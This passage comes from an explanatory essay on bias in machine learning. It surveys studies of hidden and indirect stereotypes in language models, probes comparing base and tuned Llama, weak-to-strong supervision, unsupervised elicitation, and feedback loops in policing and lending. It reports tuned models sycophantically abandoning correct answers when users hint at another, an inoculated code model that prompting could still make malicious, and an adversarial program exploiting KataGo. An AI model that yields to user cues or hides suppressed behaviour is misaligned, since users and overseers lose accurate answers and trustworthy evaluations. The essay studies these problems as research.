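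In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, this kind of leak remained in all four image models that He and colleagues examined. Their alternative equalises the averages separately for people with and without the condition. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost to ordinary erasure. The diagnosis still gives some information about whether a tube is present, which is acceptable if the hospitals meant to share the diagnosis. In hiring, choosing between the two erasers resembles choosing between demographic parity and equalised odds, and someone has to choose before a formula can remove the bias.

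### Direct and indirect questions

Training can also hide a language model's bias by teaching the model which questions to answer carefully. Psychologists have long used implicit association tests to find links between groups and traits that people do not report when asked. Researchers have since looked in language models for associations that the models do not state when asked directly.

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models statements in African American English and standard American English and asked about the speakers without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to suggest convicting them of crimes, although the same models described Black people fairly positively when asked directly. In 2025, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues adapted the implicit association test and found pervasive bias in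 models that pass direct tests. A third group reported that year that larger models show less direct bias but more indirect bias.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent comparison in *Redirected, Not Removed*. They all work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security company with a commercial interest in showing that ordinary safety training falls short. They gave seven models about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias, including caste, accent and social class. Two of the seven tasks were direct, such as choosing which of two people should receive an honour. Four were indirect, such as choosing a caste from a list to complete a sentence about a "pure and sacred" person. The seventh, writing a longer passage, was in between. The stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotyped choice.

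They conclude that models counter stereotypes on direct tasks and reproduce them on indirect ones. Their tables show something less tidy:

| Model | Decision prompts answered | Average stereotype score, direct tasks | Average stereotype score, indirect tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 53.3% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% | 84.8% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 55% | 73.1% | 60.4% |
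| Grok-4.1, without reasoning | 15% | 90.8% | 78.5% |
| Grok-4.1, with reasoning | 16% | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 10% | 78.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5% | 64.3% | 71.7% |

In four of the seven models, the direct tasks produced more stereotyped answers than the indirect ones. On the decision task, which was the most direct, models that answered chose the stereotype 98% of the time. The gap that Kumar and colleagues emphasise most is also in this unexpected direction. GPT-5.4-mini made the stereotyped choice in 100% of its decisions but only 57% of its sentence completions.

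They attribute this to refusals, since a model that declines a question has not expressed a bias. That is fair for GPT-OSS-120B, which answered only 136 of the 2,478 decision prompts, so its score of 100% describes only those answers. But outright refusals cannot explain most of the missing answers. Kumar and colleagues put refusals on this task at 16% on average, but about 72% of the responses are missing from the scores. The rest presumably went off topic or repeated the prompt, so the scores may describe an unusual selection of cases.

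The wording of the tasks also matters. The fill-in-the-blank task offered a list of groups but no neutral option, and every model scored about 99%. In another indirect task, models had to continue a story and could choose a neutral option. Scores ranged from 15% to 38%, while picking at random among the three options would give 33%. In the association test, models had to assign two people to jobs according to "common societal perceptions", so a stereotyped answer could mean the model had just followed the instruction. Even so, GPT-5.4-mini gave a stereotyped answer only 7% of the time.

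One result is easier to interpret because it compares similar questions within a single task. Models declined to link a low-status caste with words like "polluted" 8.7% of the time, but a high-status caste with words like "pure" only 1.0% of the time. For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. Safety training may have taught the models to avoid insults more than to avoid the social ranking those insults imply.

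The study supports the view that a model's measured bias depends heavily on how someone asks. It cannot show that training redirected a bias, because none of the models were tested before that training. Kumar and colleagues point to Grok, which they regard as less aligned and which scored high on most tasks, but Grok differs from the other models in many ways besides its safety training.

### Comparing a model before and after tuning

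Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared how the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters handled party politics. Given the words "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model continued in the foundation's own voice, praising free enterprise and limited government. The tuned model described the foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

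To look inside the models, Tam used a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its output. The probe learned from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. For the tuned model, it could rank a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time. Its weights define a direction ω̂ in the model's internal activity h, and the product

$$s=h\cdot\hat\omega$$

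gives any text a partisan score, much as w·g gave each word a gender score. Across 84 prompts, the scores covered a range of 1.753 in the base model and about 0.4 in the tuned one, a reduction of more than fourfold. The standard deviation, which depends less on a few extreme prompts, fell from 0.235 to 0.07.

Tam concludes that tuning kept the model's knowledge of party politics but disconnected it from the model's writing. The tuned model still has the knowledge, since the probe can tell the parties' tweets apart. The comparison with the base model is weaker because Tam trained the probe only on the tuned model. As Tam acknowledges, the base model's scores on it may not measure partisanship. A second probe, trained on the base model, would have shown how the two models' signals compare.

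A probe can also mislead. Nearly all of the tuned model's scores were on the Republican side of zero, although its answers were balanced. About two thirds of the average score was a constant that came from the collection of tweets. Much of the rest came from a pattern of activity associated with numbered lists and formal citations, a style that Republican members happened to use more in their tweets.

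Tam found further evidence of a disconnection by changing the activity directly. Strengthening patterns linked to partisan policy arguments made the base model's text partisan, while the tuned model's text stayed balanced. Tam warns that this neutrality is fragile and that the underlying structure can be reactivated.

Tuning can introduce biases that were not left over from the base model. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied one such bias in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They tested how often base and tuned versions of five models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, gave up a correct answer because of an irrelevant cue, such as a user remarking that the answer is probably C. Llama's tuned version gave in about 5,950 times and its base version 11 times. Three other families showed the same pattern, but Qwen's base model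 gave in more often than its tuned version.

The developers of OLMo, an open model, published its intermediate versions, so Gupta and colleagues could see when the change happened. After training on example answers, but before any preference tuning, the model gave in on 57.7% of the questions it could otherwise answer, up from 5.3%.

They also trained separate probes on the base models' activity, which Tam did not do. They repeated the test with the cues removed to check that the probes were not just detecting hard questions. In four of the five families, the base models contained only a weak trace of the cue's effect. So the training that made these models helpful seems to have created most of this bias, and there was no older version of it to suppress.

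### Self-correction and direct intervention

The best evidence that further training can reduce a stereotype's influence comes from work on self-correction. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) began by showing that models correct themselves badly without special training. When the researchers inserted a stereotyped step into a model's written reasoning, the model often wrote "Wait" or "But", then reached the biased conclusion anyway. Asking models to review their finished answers made the answers worse; for example, Qwen3-8B's average score across eight tests of fairness and general ability fell from 77.5 to 64.0.

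Feng and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of biased and corrected answers to 10,000 questions from BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question is ambiguous. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the good explanations. In a later stage, the model revised its own answers to 5,000 unlabelled questions, and the researchers kept a revision for training only if its conclusion had stopped changing. Asking the trained model to review its answers now helped slightly, raising its average from 81.7 to 82.1.

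On 1,000 BBQ questions, training reduced errors from 89 to 26, but a drop in stereotyped errors explains only part of the improvement. The researchers found stereotyped reasoning in 29% of the original errors and 23% of the remaining ones, or about 26 errors before training and 6 after. The other 43 errors that training eliminated did not involve stereotyped reasoning. The share of all reasoning steps that relied on a stereotype fell only from 9.3% to 8.0%, so the trained model still produced stereotyped steps nearly as often, but they led to a wrong answer much less often.

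Since the training used BBQ questions, results on other tests matter more. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 65.8% on a test of loan decisions and from 68.8% to 71.2% on a test that compares stereotyped sentences with their opposites. It fell from 72.4% to 72.1% on a test of toxic comments. Feng and colleagues also report success with a Llama model, but nearly every score reported for the trained Llama is identical to the corresponding score for Qwen. Two different models are very unlikely to produce that by chance, so the Llama results should not count as a replication until someone explains the match.

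A more direct approach changes a model's internal activity while it answers. For each kind of cue, Gupta and colleagues averaged the activity on questions where the model followed the cue, subtracted the average on questions where it didn't, and called the difference the bias direction. Subtracting a multiple of this direction from the model's activity corrected 7% to 20% of the answers that the cues had made wrong, depending on the model. Subtracting a random direction of the same size corrected less than 5%.

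The intervention did modest harm on average, but the harm could cancel much of the benefit. In the model from the French company Mistral, it restored 13.2% of the answers the cue had spoiled and spoiled 9.6% of those that had survived, a small net gain if the two groups were the same size. One direction also did not work equally well for every bias. A user's suggested answer and a fake earlier answer from the model itself had different directions inside the models, although the two cues seem similar.

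Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for units in reward models whose activity rose or fell with an answer's length, bold text, exclamation marks and similar features. They fixed those units, less than 2% of the total, at their median values. In one reward model, this raised accuracy on comparisons where the shorter answer was better only from 77.9% to 78.0%. Subtracting a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy where the longer answer was better from 95.1% to 93.5%.

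The edit helped more with language models trained on the reward models' choices. With one reward model, the edit raised Llama's win rate against a fixed opponent from 47.5% to 50.1%, while the length penalty cut it to 40.2%. However, the average answer stayed as long as before the edit, at about 2,200 on the benchmark's length measure, whereas the penalty shortened it by more than a quarter. If the aim was to stop rewarding length for its own sake, it is hard to say that the edit removed the bias.

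### Whether knowing a stereotype is a bias

Feng and colleagues' model still produced stereotyped steps but acted on them less often, and Tam's tuned model still represented party politics but wrote neutrally. Whether these models remain biased depends on what "biased" means. If a system has overcome a bias when its behaviour no longer depends on it, then knowing a stereotype is not itself a bias. People who study prejudice know many stereotypes, and a model that filters abusive messages needs to recognise them. A model that knew nothing about party politics could not have described the Heritage Foundation.

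The reason to worry about a model's knowledge of stereotypes is that the model must behave without bias even in situations nobody has tested. A stored association can affect a decision whenever the training that suppresses it does not apply. The word vectors carry this risk, since a later program could use a pattern that the original test did not measure. Kumar and colleagues also treat a stereotyped completion as a harm in itself, because it repeats a demeaning picture of a group. That argument is convincing when a model adds the stereotype to a story without being asked for it, but less so when the prompt is a question about what society believes or when every available option is the name of a group.

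Describing an association is different from using it. A model describes one when it explains which castes people have called "pure", and uses one if changing only the caste in a loan application changes its decision. Erasing the model's knowledge of the association would stop both, but the model could then no longer explain or detect prejudice. For most purposes the aim should be to remove the use, which is harder to check because it can occur in any task.

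### How to tell removal from suppression

A convincing test therefore has to cover both the model's behaviour and its internal workings. To test behaviour, testers should change only the social group mentioned, across several kinds of task, including realistic ones that do not look like bias tests and did not appear in training. Each task should offer a neutral answer where a sensible person would want one. Testers should count refusals and unusable answers, and compare scores with random guessing. They should also check the answers to direct questions about stereotypes, because a model that refuses to discuss caste at all may appear unbiased while being useless to someone studying discrimination.

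Researchers should try to recover the attribute from inside the model with both linear and non-linear classifiers, on new data, and separately among people who are alike in the respects that matter to the task. They need to train a separate classifier for each version of the model and include a control, like Gupta and colleagues' prompts without cues, to rule out explanations such as difficulty or writing style. Finding the attribute does not prove that the model uses it, so they must also change the relevant activity inside the model and see whether its decisions change. Failing to find the attribute is informative only to the extent that the search was thorough. They can check the search by planting a known bias in a copy of the model, suppressing it with ordinary tuning, and seeing whether the search still finds it.

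Testers should also repeat the behavioural tests after later training and in unfamiliar settings, where suppression is most likely to fail. The inoculated code-writing model would have passed a test that used only ordinary conversations, even though prompting could still make it behave maliciously.

With a small model, researchers can also compare its decisions with those of a second copy trained on data without the bias, allowing for the variation expected between two runs on the same data. They can't do this for a leading chatbot because nobody has an unbiased copy of the internet to train the second copy on.

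## Learning to outperform biased teachers

A model trained on flawed examples can sometimes do better than the people who made them. The simplest way is majority vote. Suppose eleven judges each assess a job applicant correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right about 92% of the time, because six or more judges are seldom wrong about the same applicant. If the judges are all wrong about the same applicants, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as each judge.

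Most groups of judges make both independent and shared errors. Suppose 20% of applicants have employment gaps, and each judge is right about only 10% of those applicants but 85% of the others. Each judge's overall accuracy is 70%. The majority vote is correct for about 80% of applicants, because it is almost always right about those without gaps and almost always wrong about those with them. Adding a thousand more judges would not raise that figure. Voting removes the independent errors but makes the shared bias slightly worse, since a single judge was right about a tenth of the applicants with gaps.

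### Imitating a crowd of chess players

A language model can perform this kind of vote without an explicit count. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) trained small models to predict the next move in game records from Lichess, a free chess website. Each model was trained only on games by players up to a certain rating, and the records included neither the ratings nor the rules.

A model trained to imitate players learns to give each move roughly the probability with which they chose it. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest divide evenly among six mistakes. A model that draws its moves with these probabilities finds the best move 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model cannot outplay the best of the players it imitates, at least when every player contributes equally to every position. But users can lower the model's temperature,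 a setting that shifts probability towards the likeliest moves. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always plays the most popular move, which here is the best one. If 60% of players had instead made the same mistake, lowering the temperature would make the model repeat it nearly every time.

With the temperature near zero, a model trained on players rated up to 1000 and another trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

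A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random slips. In positions common enough to compare, players' moves became less varied as the rating limit rose. This supports the explanation, but the comparison covers only three sets of games and leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique.

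The correct answer can win with less than half of the votes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 100 simulated writers each knew 20% of a set of invented facts, but a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. The wrong answers were scattered among many alternatives, so the right one was usually the most common.

Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, but a model can still learn the right answer if people write more about what they know. If 1,000 people with the same mistaken belief about the law write one post each, and 50 lawyers write 40 posts each, the correct version appears twice as often as the mistake. A model may also combine knowledge from different people. If one writer knows who wrote a novel and another knows where that novelist was born, the model may learn where the novel's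 author was born, although neither writer could say. Neither route requires people's errors to be independent, but somebody has to have written down the correct information.

### Learning from a weaker model

People may one day have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. To study this in advance, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the people. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model, the student, recovered:

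$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

Students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
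|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of gradually larger models, each on the labels of the one before |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the answers, ignoring the preferences |

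The poor result on the last task matters most for preference tuning, because reward models perform that task. Burns and colleagues do not know why the result was so much worse than on the language tasks.

They think the successes occurred because the large model had already learned a great deal about these tasks from text prediction, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do. But the student can also learn the teacher's mistakes, and with unlimited labels it should copy the teacher exactly and recover none of the gap. (It may also pick up traits that the labels do not show, as in subliminal learning.) When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct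 answers.

Rewarding confidence reduced the copying. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the two models were close in size. It would presumably also strengthen any bias the student already had.

Later theoretical work also found dangers in copying the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the teacher's quality limits the student, and that too much training makes the student overfit the teacher's errors. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied teachers that have learned a misleading cue, such as the grass behind cows. In their mathematical model, if cows away from grass are equally common in the teacher's and the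 student's training pictures, the student beats the teacher once it has enough labels. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels. Giving the student a balanced set of pictures may therefore not help if the teacher learned from an unbalanced one. In tests on real pictures, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved results, without anyone having to mark which pictures had unusual backgrounds.

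### Results from 2026

Another approach is to discard the labels most likely to be wrong. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network to predict, from a teacher's internal activity, whether the teacher's answer was correct. The network learned from questions with known answers in one test, then chose which of the teacher's labels to keep on other tests. In one case, a teacher that was 43.1% accurate labelled multiple-choice questions for a student about 13 times its size. The student's accuracy was 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen labels, 80.9% after training on the labels the network kept, and 81.2% after training on correct labels.

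The size of this improvement depends on the starting point. The formula above measures from the teacher's score, and by that measure the student had recovered 81% of the gap before any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure from the untrained student's score, which gives 12% for random labels and 96% for trusted ones. The network became less reliable when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. The questions with known answers are a trusted sample from a related task, so if they shared the teacher's bias, the network would learn to trust biased labels.

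AI systems have also searched for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. One of their methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how often the teacher errs on each kind of example and uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the student's first answer.

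Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method, when applied to other tasks, recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

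The copies of Claude could also submit unlimited sets of predictions and see how each scored against the correct labels. Those labels therefore helped to select the method, even though no student trained on them. Nobody would have such scores for questions that people cannot answer.

### Labels from consistency alone

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the teacher altogether. Their method searches for a set of labels that fit together according to a base model, and then trains the model on them. It scores a set of labels by

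$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples})-\text{number of contradictions}$$

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets its weight. The second part penalises contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. Without this penalty, the search could score highly by giving every example the same label.

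Suppose there are four statements to label: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Labelling the second and fourth true and the others false avoids contradictions, and each label makes the others easier to predict. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, some that lower it, so it can recover from bad initial labels.

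The method was nearly as accurate as training on correct labels. It scored 77.0% at checking solutions to maths problems, compared with 78.1% for correct labels, and 90.9% at recognising common misconceptions, compared with 92.0%. It guessed which of two blog posts a man had written with 79.7% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people.

The method judged which answer was more helpful and harmless with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for training on human labels. Each human training label came from one person, but the test counted the majority view of four people as correct. The method therefore predicted the majority view better than training on individual people's labels did. If most people prefer longer answers, a model that shares this preference would also score well on such a test.

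Wen and colleagues also trained a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4, using a reward model that had learned from 5,000 comparisons labelled in this way. On average, the chatbot matched a version trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model gave the scores, so the comparison could miss a bias that the scoring model shared with the chatbot.

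*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains the method's success by treating the base model as a prior. The most coherent labels are those with the shortest description, given what the base model already predicts. This is a good reason to expect accurate labels where the base model's knowledge is accurate, but elsewhere the labels will reflect its errors. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied the method to predicting the opinions of different groups of people. Overall, its labels worked about as well as labels from the people themselves. Compared with using no examples, the method greatly improved predictions for Turkey and Jordan, did not significantly improve them for Nigeria or Russia, and made them worse for Brazil.

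### When consistency finds the wrong concept

The formula for U has no term for truth. Suppose 1,000 political statements are labelled true or false, and the model gives each label a probability of 80% given the others. If the statements are labelled left-wing or right-wing instead, it gives each label 90%. The negative log-probabilities then add up to about 322 bits for the true-or-false labels and 152 bits for the political ones, so the search favours the political labels. More statements would widen the difference.

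Wen and colleagues tested a simpler way their method could fail. They defined the "better" of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, then tested whether their method could pick it. The method did no better than chance, because the base model didn't associate good poems with the sun.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether a more noticeable concept could displace the right one. They included a variant of Wen and colleagues' method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy, but not the method itself. In one test, a language model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. When the text said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra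 punctuation had a smaller effect, and changing the tense had almost none.

They also used statements from a fact-checking website, in which truth and political leaning were unrelated. For nearly all the methods, the true-or-false labels matched political leaning better than truth. One of these methods had been trained on simple statements, with known answers, about which of two numbers was larger. Combining such known answers with a search for consistency helped only partly. The methods also labelled political opinions, which had no correct label, about as confidently as maths solutions.

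These tests mostly used a small model from 2024, and a more capable model might represent truth more clearly. But people would use such methods mainly when they had no correct labels, and without those labels they could not tell if the method had found the wrong concept.

### Which rule is easier to learn

A student can outperform a biased teacher when the correct answer is easier for it to represent than the teacher's systematic error. The description lengths used earlier for the snowmobile classifier show why. Suppose the student already has a concept of the correct answer, and the teacher is wrong on 20% of examples. If the student describes the labels as "the correct answer, with exceptions", specifying the exceptions takes about 0.72 bits per example. Describing them as "whatever this teacher would answer" avoids the exceptions but requires describing the pattern in the teacher's mistakes.

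If the pattern in the teacher's mistakes takes 3,000 extra bits to describe, the correct answer gives the shorter description up to about 4,200 examples. If the student already has a concept that captures the mistakes, the pattern might take only 50 bits, and copying the teacher would give the shorter description after about 70 examples. If the mistakes are random, there is no pattern to learn, and the correct answer gives the shorter description for any number of examples.

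The experiments with small teachers fit this account. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their teacher's mistakes less often than smaller students, and that students did better when the mistakes were harder to imitate. They warn that human mistakes may be easier to imitate, because language models learn to predict what people would say. The correct answers may also have been unusually easy to find in these experiments, since the models' training data probably included text about many of the tasks.

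The invented company's hiring records are a hard case by this standard. A language model is trained on a lot of text about how managers view employment gaps, so it can probably represent "a manager would hire this person" as easily as "this person is qualified". The first also fits the records better.

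## Gathering new evidence: feedback loops, experiments and checkable goals

The invented company's hiring records are fixed, and nearly every remedy so far has relied on fixed records. A system that acts in the world keeps producing new records. When software picks the applicants, patrols or patients, its choices also determine which outcomes people can observe. This can preserve an early bias indefinitely or expose it.

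### How patrols confirm their own predictions

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers, and the crimes those officers find go into the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls represent recorded crimes in district A, and black balls represent those in district B. Every morning an officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. In the simplest version, crime is equally common in both districts, and the officer is unprejudiced and finds it at the true rate.

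The urn starts with one red ball and one black. If the first recorded crime is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the next patrol goes to A with probability 2/3. Another crime there raises this to 3/4, and a third to 4/5. The first three recorded crimes all fall in the same district half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the officer chose by tossing a coin. After 98 crimes, every split of the 100 balls from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so the chance that one district has at least 90% of the recorded crimes is about one in five.

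In the long run, A's share settles at a random value drawn from the Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. Two people who began with different Beta priors about a coin ended up agreeing because the coin landed the same way whatever they believed, but here the officer's belief determines which district is observed. If the record starts with 20 crimes in A and 10 in B, perhaps because police used to visit A more often, A's long-run share will be two thirds on average, with about a two in three chance of falling between 58% and 75%. More patrols do not bring the share back to a half, though an officer who chose districts at random would eventually correct the old record.

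If the crime rates differ at all, the district with more crime gets every patrol in the very long run. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%. With rates that close, B's record would have to grow about thirty-billion-fold before its share rose from 50% to 90%, so the starting record and early luck matter far more in practice.

Patrols concentrate in one area faster when crime rates differ more and old records are dropped sooner. In a simulation based on drug use in Oakland, California, where old records gradually dropped out, the urn model eventually assigned all patrols to the first of two areas, although a split in proportion to crime would have sent 57% there. Calls from residents reduce the error because they do not depend on where the police are. If area A has half as much crime as area B, and calls and patrols count equally, A's share of patrols settles at 27%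 instead of the correct 33%.

The correction is to discard some of the records, in proportion to how often police visit. Let p be the share of patrols that go to A, and let λ be the crime rate in each district. If officers throw away a crime found in A with probability p, and one found in B with probability 1 − p, the chances of adding a record on a given day are

$$\text{A: }\;p\,\lambda_A\,(1-p)\qquad\qquad\text{B: }\;(1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p$$

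The factor p(1 − p) is the same for both, so the records grow in proportion to the true crime rates. For example, if 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime, officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping a tenth of the records from A and nine tenths of those from B leaves nine from each. Ensign and colleagues prove that filtering the records this way brings the urn to the right proportions. In simulations, filtering the inputs to PredPol, a commercial system, also worked, without any change to the software.

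The repair is slow where patrols are most uneven. At 900 patrols to 100, officers keep 18 of every 100 crimes they find in the record, but at 990 to 10 they keep only two. The repair also assumes that officers find crime at the true rate. If they make more arrests in A for the same behaviour, the corrected record will still contain that difference.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Lenders have a similar problem with the people they turn away. If a model accepts someone who cannot repay, the default appears in the records, but if it rejects someone who would have repaid, the records never show the mistake. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The standard example is bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant will return for trial only by releasing them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing credit models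 on approved applicants systematically misstates the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

Most of the data can be missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, an American online lender. In the study's 2012 sample, LendingClub decided on 390,644 applications and issued 53,367 loans, and 8,644 of those borrowers (16%) defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. From the records alone, the default rate if every applicant had received a loan could be anywhere from 2%, if all of those rejected would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have.

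Some systems make this worse by treating a missing outcome as a negative one. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes medical models that learn from laboratory results and count every untested patient as healthy. Doctors test women for heart disease less often than they should, so a model trained this way may learn that women seldom need the test and recommend it to them even less.

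A more careful approach is to estimate the missing outcomes. Chang and Wiens fill them in with a model's own predictions, then adjust those predictions using each patient's chance of having been tested. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also uses predicted labels, to measure unfairness across a whole population. In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) extrapolated from funded loans to unfunded applications. They had to test their method on simulated defaults because the unfunded applications had no real repayment outcomes.

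Estimates like these work when rejected applicants behave like accepted ones with the same recorded features. They go wrong if loan officers relied on information that wasn't recorded. They also need accepted applicants to extrapolate from. LendingClub issued no loans to the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660, so a model's predictions about them come from its inductive bias.

### Lending to a few people the model would reject

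The direct way to find out whether a model is wrong about the people it rejects is to accept some of them. Suppose a lender earns $100 when a borrower repays and loses $500 when a borrower defaults, so it breaks even if 83% repay. Its model predicts that only 75% of people with short credit histories will repay, so it rejects all 10,000 who apply. The lender then picks 400 of them at random and lends to them anyway. If the true repayment rate is 90%, about 360 will repay and the lender will make about $16,000 on the experiment. The margin of error is three percentage points, which is small enough to show that the model was wrong.

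If the model was right, 100 of the 400 default and the lender loses $20,000. Each of those 100 people also now has a default on their credit record. A court that released defendants at random would put people at risk who had no part in the decision, whereas a hospital that gave extra blood tests would mostly take up its patients' time. Refusing to experiment also harms the people the model wrongly rejects, but that harm is easier to overlook because it leaves no record.

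To combine the random loans with ordinary ones, the lender weights each outcome by the inverse of that applicant's chance of getting a loan. With N applicants, and with y equal to 1 for a repaid loan, the estimated repayment rate is

$$\hat q=\frac1N\sum_{i\ \text{accepted}}\frac{y_i}{e_i}$$

where e is the chance of acceptance. It is 1 for applicants the model approves and 0.04 for those in the lottery, so each lottery loan stands for 25 people. As Ensign and colleagues point out, their correction for patrols is a version of the same idea, which survey statisticians have used since 1952.

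The formula works only if e is above zero for every relevant kind of applicant. Weighting cannot make up for a group that the lender never lends to, such as LendingClub's applicants below 660. Very small values of e also cause trouble, because at 1 in 1,000 a single default would count as a thousand defaults. A lender can keep the cost down by giving people near the cut-off a better chance of a loan, provided that it records each applicant's chance and leaves nobody at zero. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) develops an exploration-based method for collecting data in settings like this.

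These experiments recover missing outcomes but do not correct wrongly recorded ones. The company that underrates applicants with employment gaps could hire a few dozen of them at random, but if the same managers reviewed their performance, the new labels would reflect the same prejudice.

### Learning from the rules of a game

In some tasks, a system can run as many experiments as it needs, at no risk to anyone, and measure the results exactly. Board games are the classic example. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had learned partly from human games, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

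At each position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network gave a probability p for every move and a forecast v of who would win. The program then simulated 1,600 continuations, which produced better move probabilities, π. When the game ended, the result z was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training adjusted the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_{\text{moves}}\pi\log p$$

The first term trains the network to predict results, and the second trains it to choose immediately the moves that it had previously found only by searching. The early games were random, but a better network improved the next search, which in turn improved the network. According to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*, the program overtook its predecessor within 36 hours, and three days of training produced 4.9 million games. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, and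 it had found moves of its own during training, as Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported.

AlphaGo Zero could not inherit human misconceptions about Go, because it learned without any human games. But self-play is also a feedback loop, since the program practises only in positions that its own moves lead to. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a rival program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman program that had learned in much the same way. The rival won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat the rival. It had found a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged and had seldom met, even in millions of practice games.

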